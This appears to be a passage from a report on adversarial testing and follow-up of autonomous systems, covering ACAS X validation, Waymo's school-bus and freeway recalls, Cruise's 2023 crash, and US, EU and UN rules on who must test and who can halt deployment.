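Some of the failures that Lee and colleagues found in stress tests and reported to the developers could not be fixed without drawbacks. When an aircraft in level flight suddenly dived towards another, ACAS X could have prevented the near collision by intervening earlier, but it would then have alerted pilots more often in harmless encounters. Pilots who receive too many needless alerts may stop trusting the system. Since the dives were extremely unlikely, it was reasonable to consider not fixing that failure.

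In the scripted flight tests described earlier, the team also collected pilots' opinions of the alerts. A more mature version then flew across the United States for nine months in unscripted encounters. This operational evaluation showed that the early traffic warnings needed updating and the software for tracking other aircraft needed further adjustment. Simulation had not settled either issue, which is a good reason to run a long trial even after billions of simulated flight hours.

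RTCA, the US body that develops aviation standards, accepted ACAS X in September 2018. *ED-256 Ch. 1*, a revision by RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE, later corrected problems that appeared when companies first implemented the standard. The FAA order that lets manufacturers seek approval for their equipment took effect on 28 February 2020.

### The European tests

European authorities examined the system themselves before accepting it. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compared ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, with TCAS in simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, looked mainly for measures on which the new system was worse.

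Overall, ACAS Xa performed better than TCAS. It reduced risk by 16–24% when pilots followed the system's instructions and by about 47% when one pilot did not. It also issued about 60% fewer instructions. But TCAS was more effective between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft carried a collision-avoidance system. ACAS Xa's disadvantage there was about a tenth the size of its overall benefit.

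In encounters with an aircraft that had no collision avoidance system, ACAS Xa also failed more often than TCAS to issue a traffic warning at least five seconds before an instruction (104 times, against 71). EUROCONTROL recommended telling pilots about this in training, which counts as a human procedure in the ranking above and leaves the system's behaviour unchanged.

European tests had also shown that ACAS Xa's instructions sometimes caused near collisions when aircraft climbed or descended quickly at fairly low altitude. The designers wrote a change, CP002, to address this. RTCA and EUROCAE met on 15 November 2022 to decide whether to include it in the next version of the standard, and the minutes (RTCA, 2022) show how a sound fix can be held up.

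As its designers intended, CP002 reduced those near collisions and roughly halved one unwanted type of instruction. But EUROCONTROL's tests suggested that it caused more near collisions in another group of encounters, known as SA01, especially when one pilot didn't respond. EUROCONTROL had not yet validated its model of those encounters and expected to need at least a year to collect the data.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory analysed CP002 for the FAA and found that its benefits far outweighed its drawbacks. But the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, considered CP002 insufficiently validated and needed the final standard by July 2023 to keep its rule-making on schedule. The committees deferred CP002, with the FAA abstaining. Neal Suchy, who managed the FAA programme, pointed out that the original weakness would remain without it.

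Deferring the change was defensible because ACAS Xa was safer than TCAS overall even without it, and a long delay could have kept the older system in use. But the committees knowingly published a standard with a weakness they had a partial fix for. They also deferred three smaller changes at the same meeting, two because the situations they addressed were extremely rare and one because it had no effect on how the system worked.

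EUROCAE's *ED-256A* (2023) announced the revised standard that June. EASA's *Implementation of the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment* (2024) left out ACAS Xo, a variant for special operations, because nobody had assessed it in European airspace, which in effect narrowed the domain to what the evidence covered. The European Union (2025) then allowed large aeroplanes to carry ACAS Xa instead of TCAS, and FlightGlobal reported that the rule would take effect on 10 March.

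### Which changes came from a finding?

| Where the problem appeared | Documented result |
|---|---|
| Tracking tests with European data | EUROCONTROL reports that developers used the results to improve the tracking software |
| Nine-month operational evaluation | Katz and colleagues report that traffic warnings and tracking needed changes |
| First products built to the standard | EUROCAE published corrections |
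| European safety validation | Designers wrote CP002, which the committees deferred |
| Stress tests with three aircraft | Developers were already working on the coordination flaw |
| Stress tests with two aircraft | Lee and colleagues link no particular design change to them |

Lee and colleagues say that their stress test results contributed to the case for certifying ACAS X, which is useful because regulators need to know what risks remain. There is no public evidence that adaptive stress testing led to a specific repair in the system, though it may have influenced the design in unpublished ways. The clearest links between a problem and a change come from flight trials, tests on recorded data and manufacturers' experience.

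Tracing a repair to the finding behind it is difficult partly for technical reasons. When engineers change one line of a rule-based system, they can add a note saying which failure led to the change. A recalculated table reflects many aims at once, so even its designers may struggle to say which finding altered which number. To trace its repairs, a team has to record, for each finding, the version that failed, the change it made in response and the version that passed.

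EUROCONTROL wants ACAS Xa monitored after approval, throughout its working life. It notes that developers checked the tracking software on only tens of thousands of flight hours, far fewer than the billions simulated for the collision-avoidance logic, and that two recent bugs in TCAS equipment passed careful validation, then took more than a year to detect and correct.

### Three standards that require follow-up

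The ACAS X committees included regulators, manufacturers and pilots, but a company that builds a driverless vehicle may have nobody outside its own staff asking what happened to a finding. Three engineering standards require companies that claim to follow them to act on findings. Two of these apply only to road vehicles, so the example here puts the drone's stereo camera on a driverless delivery van.

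ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise although nothing has broken. The Tempe crash fits this description well. The standard classifies situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. A red team that discovers the striped wall moves it from the unknown hazards to the known ones.

The engineers then have to identify the weakness in the design (the software confuses similar stripes) and the condition that triggers it (a repeated pattern at certain spacings). They must improve the function, restrict its use or find another way to reduce the risk. They also have to test known situations, look for unknown ones, and show that the remaining risk meets criteria they set. Their duties continue after the van goes on sale, because new hazards may appear on the road.

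ISO/SAE 21434, from 2021, applies when somebody could cause the failure on purpose, for instance by projecting stripes onto the vehicle ahead. Engineers describe the attack step by step and rate its impact on safety, finances, operations and privacy. They also rate how feasible the attack is, which can depend on the time, skill, knowledge, equipment and access it requires. The two ratings determine the risk level, and the company must decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

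If the company accepts the risk, it has to record why and watch for information that would change the decision, such as a published method that makes the attack easier. The striped pattern can cause accidents and can also be used in attacks, so the finding belongs in both the ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 processes.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, can connect the two. The standard covers autonomous products, chiefly driverless vehicles, and requires a safety case that an independent assessor can examine. If the van's safety case includes the claim that its camera can measure the distance to any vehicle ahead, the finding disproves that claim, and the company has to fix the argument in the safety case as well as the software.

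The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements used to detect when a claim may no longer be true. One example is how often the camera and radar disagree. If the safety case assumes ten disagreements a year and the vans record ten in a month, the company must investigate even if nobody has been hurt.

None of the three standards sets a maximum failure rate. ISO 21448 calls for developers to justify their own criteria, ISO/SAE 21434 allows them to accept a risk if they explain the decision, and UL 4600 is used to assess whether the evidence supports the argument. A company could follow all three and still choose a failure rate that the public would reject, so protection depends heavily on who reviews that choice and how much they know about the finding.

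## Why do some failures return after they have been fixed?

Waymo's driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but in two cases they kept making a dangerous mistake after the company installed a fix. In 2025 they began driving past school buses that had stopped for children, and in 2026 they drove into freeway lanes closed for construction. Waymo's recall filings and the regulators' documents record both cases almost step by step.

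### Stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped. Waymo's cars broke this rule, and the company explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the road safety regulator, NHTSA. A feature of the software kept the cars from blocking "priority vehicles", including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on while the stop arm was still out.

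Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus, then drove on. The same day, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped at a side street, then drove around the front of a school bus and along its other side as students were getting off. A media report about the Atlanta incident led the regulator, NHTSA, to open an investigation on 17 October, recorded in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

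Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in such events. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to send out a correction before the next scheduled release, and Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritized clearing the way over staying stopped for a bus. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, the last on 14 November, and reported no collisions. It filed the recall on 10 December, after completing the repair. Shepardson (2025) reported in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* that the company believed the updates had meaningfully improved performance.

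Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally, however. Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defects office, noted in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email of 24 November, that the Austin school district had documented 19 violations. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while students were being picked up and dropped off. Waymo refused, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. The district counted five violations in November after Waymo's updates and another on 1 December. Some of the cars involved in November may not have had the correction yet, but all the cars had it by 1 December.

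A year later, NHTSA began examining whether the repair was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair.

The repair may have reduced violations even though most of them came after it, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months. Suppose there were 10 violations in those two months and 12 in the next four. Most would have come after the repair, but the monthly rate would have fallen from five to three. Outsiders can't do this calculation with the real figures because the public filing hides the total, as the blog Bot Mutiny notes in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

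Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. But cities detect violations differently. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, discussed this in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, soon after the NTSB inquiry opened in January 2026. He points out that most reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, whereas Atlanta relied on witnesses. Several months without a citation in Austin would be good evidence that the cars had improved there, but weaker evidence about cities without cameras.

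### The wrong answer on 12 January

The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one violation that happened after the repair. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, an empty Waymo in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to a remote assistance agent, a person who advises the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"

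The agent, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo, and nobody crashed.

The NTSB has established that the remote agent gave a wrong answer, but not why, and it has not yet determined a probable cause. The headline of the trade magazine School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes further than the investigators, who do not use the words "human error". The agent may have had a poor picture, misunderstood the question or answered too quickly, and each of these would need a different fix.

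### Closed freeway lanes

Before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public, it carried employees and guests on freeways for more than a year. It also tested the cars over millions of miles on public roads, closed courses and simulated roads, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*.

The table's entries up to June come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The autumn counts come from the new recall documents, as reported in Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

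| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, six times | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed its operations |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles |
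| 16–29 June | Received new software | Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June |
| 1 October–6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | California began action against Waymo's freeway service |
| 9 November | Three more | California's freeway ban took effect on 11 November |

Waymo first told NHTSA about the recall on 17 June, when it promised improvements without describing them in detail, and listed them in an amended notice on 2 July. The cars would recognise freeway construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards and slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned zones and gave remote agents more ways to help a car that entered one.

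Two incidents led to the ban. On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a spokesperson for California's Department of Motor Vehicles, who called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department noted that cars had kept entering construction zones despite the corrective action taken after the May incidents.

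Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets but continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents".

On 19 November, Waymo filed a new closed-lane recall covering 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo told Reuters the fault arose in unusual circumstances, with no reported collisions or injuries, and that it was still working on a remedy. The company is keeping the cars off freeways until it has one. A separate recall filed the same day, about police directing traffic by hand, followed a collision. Waymo had finished the update for that recall on 6 November.

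The counts alone don't show whether the June software helped. The cars entered closures 13 times over 38 days in spring and 11 times over 40 days in autumn, but nobody has published how far they drove on freeways in either period. Several cars can also enter the same confusing closure, and all 13 spring entries happened on three days. It would be more useful to know how many closures the cars encountered and what share they entered.

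### Was the fix too narrow?

Waymo's first fix for freeway closures was probably too narrow. After its cars drove into planned closures in Phoenix, the company made operational changes in April. Koopman suggests in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that these involved, for example, keeping cars out of construction zones already on a map. That would do little for a car that reached an unmapped closure and failed to recognise the cones. Less than a month after Waymo began its April review, seven cars drove between cones.

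The school-bus update was also too narrow to prevent the violation on 12 January. It stopped the software from driving on to clear the way, but the car in Austin drove on because a remote agent gave it a wrong answer.

Some of the violations may have had causes other than the software fault from the beginning. By 24 November, Austin had documented 19 violations, but Waymo linked only 12 citations across its whole fleet to the fault. At least seven of Austin's violations therefore led either to no citation or to one that Waymo did not link to the fault. If any of these had a different cause, the update could not have prevented similar violations later.

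The June freeway update was much broader, so it may have been too weak rather than too narrow. Engineers could test this by replaying the May closures with the June software. If the simulated car still enters them some of the time, the update is too weak. If it stays out of those closures but enters the ones from October, the update is too narrow and works only on the cases Waymo knew about. Waymo has the recordings for this comparison, but the published recall material doesn't include a result.

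### Was the case missing from the tests?

Any company planning a robotaxi service in American cities would consider school buses, but a test can include a bus and still miss the fault. If the simulation ended once the car had stopped, for example, the August release would have passed, because the mistake came when the car started moving again. A simulated bus might also have behaved too simply to trigger the wrong prediction.

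The August release passed whatever tests Waymo used, and the first known failure came about a week after it reached most of the fleet. By early 2026, the company was working with the Austin school district on tests with real school buses, to learn more about their lights and stop arms. This suggests that its earlier tests lacked some of the variety found on the road, although a company might also run such tests just to confirm a repair.

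Koopman asked whether the cars had always made this mistake or had only recently started. According to Waymo's filing, they had only recently started. The fleet had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, before the August release, so those miles were very little evidence of how cars running that release would behave around a school bus.

Ordinary driving couldn't have confirmed the repair quickly either. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and received the 12 citations over roughly seven weeks, or about one every 1.2 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen to a tenth of that would take about 36 million miles without a citation, or 18 weeks of driving with schools open throughout. Waymo began installing the correction six days after deciding to release it, so the "successful validation" it reported must have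 relied mainly on simulated or staged buses.

Waymo was still right not to wait 18 weeks, since every car would have kept the known fault in the meantime. Its refusal of the district's request was harder to justify, because keeping cars away from the buses for a few hours each school day would have protected students while Waymo gathered evidence that the repair worked.

Less is known about the freeway tests. The first freeway recall covers systems dating back to March 2022, so the fault may have existed throughout the testing that preceded the public service. If it did, public documents do not show whether those millions of miles of testing failed to reveal the fault or revealed it without leading to an adequate repair.

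### Did anyone test the remote human?

On 12 January the car correctly stopped and asked for help, but a single wrong word from the agent sent it past the bus. Uber had relied on its operator in Tempe in a similar way.

NHTSA had raised the subject 40 days earlier in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 3 December. Investigators asked what role remote assistance plays around school buses, what the criteria are for letting a car proceed, and how the company designs changes to the screens and controls that agents use.

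A red team can test agents much as it tests software, for example by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into their normal work. The scenes could show buses in low sun, partly hidden by traffic or being illegally passed by other drivers. Even if 3,000 correct answers in a row supported an error rate below one in 1,000, a fleet that sent the agents 100 questions about buses each school day could still get a wrong answer every two weeks.

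Better agents would therefore not be enough. The car could also require stronger evidence before moving than before staying still. For instance, it could wait whenever an agent answered "Yes", and keep waiting after a "No" if its own cameras still detected flashing red lights. The car would sometimes wait needlessly behind a vehicle with similar lights, but these delays are worth accepting to protect children.

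The public documents don't show whether Waymo had tested its agents in this way, or how many of the other violations involved an agent. They also don't show what part agents played in the autumn freeway incidents, although the June remedy gave them a larger role.

### Did a change cause a new conflict?

According to Waymo, the original school-bus fault arose when the new prediction method began to trigger the feature for clearing the way at the wrong time. That feature had been in the software before August without causing this behaviour. Engineers who tested each part separately could easily have approved both. Differential stress testing is well suited to finding this kind of conflict, provided that the simulation includes a realistic stopped bus.

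There is no comparable evidence about the violations after November. Along with the correction, Waymo made other changes to how its cars behave near school buses, and any of them could have had side effects. NHTSA is still investigating the causes.

The freeway fault may also have involved a conflict, though not necessarily a new one. Waymo told NHTSA that its cars had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of construction zones, had failed to recognise the zones, or both. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the May incidents, told reporters that the trouble started as the car approached a point where several lanes were merging, according to The Washington Times (2026). His account is consistent with Waymo's explanation but can't establish the cause.

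Changing the order of priorities to resolve one conflict can create another. A car that gives more weight to construction zones may have less room to avoid a truck drifting out of the next lane. Nothing published so far links the autumn incidents to such a side effect of the June update.

### Cruise in October 2023

An earlier crash shows how a rule meant to keep traffic moving can injure someone, and how a company's reporting can hide the failure that needs fixing. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

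Pulling over is sensible after a minor collision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another collision. But this car had a person underneath it and should have stayed where it was. Either Cruise's tests had never included someone trapped under the car after a misclassified impact, or they had and nobody acted on the result.

Cruise left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA. Its staff played a video of the crash for California officials the next day without mentioning the dragging aloud, and the two sides later disagreed about how much of the video the officials had seen. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. A California State Assembly document lists Cruise as the only company to have lost both its deployment permit and its driverless testing permit.

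Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change how they behave after a crash. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, so the fix was never tested for long on driverless cars in public service.

### What the companies' own testers had found

These records do not show what private red teaming found before the failures. Waymo's recall chronologies begin with incidents on the road. A red team might have reported the school-bus fault months earlier and failed to persuade anyone, or it might never have tested with a bus that stayed stopped for a full minute. The published chronology would look the same in both cases, so these failures are not evidence that Waymo did no red teaming or that its red team was incompetent.

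In a December 2025 letter, NHTSA requested every test, simulation and study related to the school-bus violations, including planned and unfinished ones, with dates and findings. That information could settle this question. The NTSB may publish some of the answers in its final report, which Koopman expected to take 12 to 24 months, so it would appear between early 2027 and early 2028.

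## Who requires this testing, and who can act on a bad result?

When NHTSA demanded Waymo's school-bus tests in December 2025, no federal rule had required the company to run any. By contrast, carmakers in Europe must test their defences against hackers before they can sell a vehicle, aviation authorities examine an airliner before it carries passengers, and the US military must test autonomous weapons against an enemy that adapts. The power to act on a bad result also varies widely.

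| | Is adversarial testing required? | Who carries it out? | Who sees the findings? | Who can stop deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, US federal rules | No | The company, if it chooses | The company, and NHTSA if it asks | NHTSA, by ordering a recall |
| Cars, California | Not by name, but a safety case is | The company | The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | The DMV, by restricting or suspending permits |
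| Cars, UN and EU rules | Yes, against cyberattacks | The manufacturer, with sample checks by the authority | The approval authority | The authority, by refusing or withdrawing approval |
| Airliners, US and Europe | Yes, for failures and increasingly for cyberattacks | The manufacturer, under supervision | The aviation authority | The authority, by refusing approval or grounding the type |
| Autonomous weapons, US | Yes | Military testers | Defence officials and, in part, Congress | Senior defence officials |

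### Self-certification in the United States

American carmakers certify their own vehicles. Many other countries require government approval before a sale, but NHTSA has explained that US law does not. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* requires a manufacturer to certify that each vehicle meets the federal safety standards, and prohibits it from issuing a certificate that reasonable care would have shown to be false or misleading in an important way. The standards cover features such as brakes, lamps and airbags. None measures how well software drives, so a car with a truthful certificate can still illegally pass a stopped school bus.

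Manufacturers don't have to run the tests described in the standards. In a 2020 notice, NHTSA confirmed that those procedures apply to its own compliance testing. Companies can choose to give NHTSA an account of how they keep the public safe. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) counts 33 companies that have done so since 2017, 24 of which had a public account in March 2026.

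A company needs NHTSA's permission to sell a vehicle that can't meet federal safety standards, such as one without a brake pedal. Each exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Fischer (2026), in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, reports that in 2026 NHTSA granted its first exemption for commercial use of purpose-built robotaxis without steering wheels or pedals. The agency could therefore decide whether to allow these vehicles before they were deployed, a power it lacks over robotaxis built from ordinary cars.

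NHTSA is planning its first standards for driving ability. The agency acknowledges on the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory website that there is no uniform way to assess driverless cars, and it proposes tests of "behavioral competencies" that are objective, practicable and repeatable. It planned to ask for public comments in October 2026, only the first step towards a rule. Jonathan Morrison, who heads the agency, aims to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

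Such tests would be a clear improvement, but they would not be red teaming. Morrison wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle passes, so the tests will have to be fixed and public. A company can then tune its software to them, much as engineers can retrain a drone on one striped wall. A search for each car's own weaknesses would be harder to game, but also harder to write into a federal standard, because two cars would face different tests. NHTSA could get some of the benefit by also requiring companies to search for failures and show what they did about them.

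### Crash reports and recalls

For now, NHTSA learns about problems mainly after they reach the road. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires named companies to report certain crashes if the automated system was in use in the 30 seconds before the crash. For driverless cars, companies have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends anyone to hospital, hits a pedestrian or cyclist, sets off an airbag or leaves a vehicle needing a tow. Less serious crashes go into monthly reports. Until 2025, companies had one day to report the worst crashes. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* defends the longer deadline by saying that staff often took several days to follow up anyway and companies usually called about notable crashes at once.

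The order covers only crashes, so it leaves out many of the best warnings. Waymo reported no collisions when its cars passed stopped school buses, so NHTSA would not have learned of those cases through the order alone. Companies also don't have to report failures that a red team produces in simulation. They must update a report when they receive new information, but they don't have to look for it.

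If NHTSA decides that a vehicle has a safety defect, it can order the manufacturer to notify owners and fix it. The U.S. Code requires NHTSA to first give the manufacturer a chance to argue that there is no defect or that the defect doesn't affect safety. Investigations generally take 4 to 18 months, according to the Congressional Research Service. Most companies recall vehicles before NHTSA orders them to, and a recall doesn't necessarily take a car off the road. Waymo, for instance, had already made the repair when it issued its first school-bus recall. NHTSA can't suspend a robotaxi company's operating licence because it doesn't issue those licences.

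### California's permits

States issue permits, and California's requirements are the most demanding described here. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out rules the state adopted on 28 April. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to offer a commercial service. Each stage requires 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. The company must also submit a safety case covering its hardware, software and operations.

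The mileage is a weak test by itself. A system no safer than the human drivers in Waymo's cities would have an 83% chance of covering 50,000 miles without an injury crash. The safety case matters much more, and how much the DMV's reviewers learn from it depends on whether they ask which failures the company looked for and how.

The DMV's new powers are more useful than its old ones. Under the 2018 rules it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so when Cruise's cars kept blocking streets in August 2023, it had to persuade the company to halve its fleet. It can now limit how many cars a company runs and when, where and in what weather they drive, or require a person on board. To get a restriction lifted, a company must submit data showing how it has dealt with the problem. The November 2026 freeway ban was a restriction of this sort, and it let Waymo continue on city streets. Local emergency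 officials can also order driverless cars out of an area, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes.

The new rules will also give the state more information about what goes wrong. According to a background paper for the California State Assembly, the DMV had learned of cars stuck in traffic only through social media and news reports. Companies must now report these stoppages, including whether several cars stopped at once, which could reveal a flaw shared across a fleet. They must also report system failures and, during testing, hard braking on faster roads. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that the new rules don't change the separate requirements the state's utilities commission sets for robotaxi companies.

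### What the UN rules require

Japan, most of Europe and many other countries approve vehicles under a 1958 UN agreement, to which the United States is not a party. UN Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, has applied to all new cars sold in the EU since July 2024. Before approval, a manufacturer must assess the risks to the vehicle, protect it against them and carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing" of the protections. The approval authority, or a laboratory working for it, then tests a sample of these protections on a real vehicle.

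This is the clearest legal duty to test a road vehicle against attackers, though the regulation lets manufacturers decide how thoroughly to test. They could hire a skilled team for six months or run a standard set of scans. The regulation's list of threats includes false satellite navigation messages but not stickers on a stop sign. Manufacturers must report to the authority at least once a year on the attacks they have detected and whether their defences still work. If they don't report or respond adequately, the authority can withdraw their security management certificate, which they need for approval.

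A second regulation would cover driving itself. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum voted for what *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) called the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) sent governments the text for countries in the 1958 agreement as draft Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth of those governments object, it will take effect after six months, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

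Manufacturers would need a safety case and a safety management system, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* adds that manufacturers would have to use credible methods, such as simulation and track tests, and that monitoring would continue after deployment. These duties would cover accidents that involve no attacker, which Regulation 155 does not. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but cautioned that they are a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

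The forum also approved a parallel text under a 1998 agreement that does include the United States. NHTSA would have to complete its own rule-making before that text bound any American company.

### Aircraft that learn

An airliner can't carry passengers until an authority has certified its design. The manufacturer does most of the testing, and in the United States the FAA lets some of the manufacturer's own employees approve parts of the work on its behalf. The rules require a search for dangerous failures, including combinations of them. Since 2021, European rules have also required new large aeroplane designs to be protected against deliberate electronic interference. The industry standard that Europe's regulator, EASA, accepts for this includes "refutation", a form of red teaming in which testers try to disprove the claim that a system is secure. The FAA has set similar security conditions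 one aircraft type at a time, and in August 2024 it proposed a general rule.

These methods assume that engineers can trace each piece of software back to a written requirement, which they often can't do with a neural network. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from systems that keep learning in flight. Engineers can test and certify a fixed version, but a system that changes itself could invalidate its own test results. The roadmap proposes starting with low-risk uses and creates no new requirements.

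EASA has gone further. Its 2024 guidance asks applicants to test how a trained model handles unusual inputs and to consider attacks such as poisoned training data. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for AI that assists people or works alongside them. It left more autonomous systems for later, so the hardest cases, such as an airliner that flies without a pilot, still lack an agreed route to approval.

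Aviation authorities can act quickly on a bad result. The FAA can issue directives that airlines must obey, and it can ground an aircraft type by emergency order. But these powers are of little use if a manufacturer keeps its findings to itself. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people and two days after China had grounded it. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the flight-control software involved in both crashes.

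Most small drones don't go through this process. Under its standard commercial rules, the FAA doesn't certify the design of drones that weigh less than 55 pounds and are flown within the pilot's sight.

### Autonomous weapons

The US military has the most explicit requirement for adversarial testing. The January 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires testing to show that an autonomous weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt and use practical countermeasures. Later software changes require regression tests, and a weapon must be tested again if machine learning changes its behaviour.

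Senior officials must approve many of these weapons twice, once before development begins and again before troops receive them. The exceptions include some systems that defend ships or bases under human supervision. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The directive doesn't cover unarmed vehicles, such as driverless supply trucks. DARPA's SABER exercises don't fill that gap, because they are research and no programme has to pass them.

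The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks the largest purchases and is independent of the programmes it examines. By law, a major weapons programme can't go beyond limited production until it has completed operational testing and the Director has reported to Congress. The Director can't veto a weapon, but Congress can refuse to pay for it. The office also publishes an annual report, which leaves out classified and sensitive results.

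In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. The Pentagon described this as removing duplication, and the armed services do have their own testers. But the cut weakens the office best placed to report bad results while the number of autonomous weapons is growing. Programmes that buy cheap drones in small batches may never be large enough to need the Director's report.

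### Which machines the EU AI Act reaches

The EU AI Act of 2024 excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It also leaves cars and aircraft mostly to their own laws, so its detailed duties for high-risk AI don't apply to them directly. But the European Commission has to take those duties into account when it writes new rules under vehicle or aviation law, and EASA's 2025 proposal is partly a response to this requirement.

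The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems would matter for testing because Article 15 requires these systems to resist errors and attacks, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to fool a model. The duties apply directly to some machines, such as surgical robots that need outside approval as medical devices, and to certain uses, such as police drones that identify people by their faces. The 2024 text also covered many factory and household robots as machinery, but under the political agreement on the Act's 2026 amendment, AI requirements for machinery are to come through the EU's machinery law.

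That amendment also delayed the high-risk duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as the police drone, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as the surgical robot.

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing on them and document the results. If a robot maker builds on such a model, the model's provider has no duty to test the robot.

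### Should companies publish what they find?

Publishing a finding lets other companies look for the same fault. The stripes that caused errors in one stereo camera also caused errors in several others, so a manufacturer that kept the discovery secret would have left its competitors' customers at risk. Publication also allows independent checks, which are impossible in Waymo's school-bus case because the total number of violations is hidden.

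Secrecy is easiest to justify for a flaw that attackers could exploit and nobody has fixed. Security researchers usually tell the manufacturer first and publish after a set period, often 90 days. That may be too short for a vehicle that needs new sensors, and some AI flaws have no known fix. The case for secrecy is much weaker for accidents. A bystander could have filmed a car misreading a line of cones, so an attacker would learn little from a published report of it.

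Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. They spend heavily to find failures, and competitors could use the results for free. In 2022 Waymo persuaded a California court to keep parts of its permit application secret, including how its cars handle some emergencies. Tesla argued in a 2025 court case that competitors could use its crash data to judge how well each version of its software works. Customers and regulators would also want the data for that purpose.

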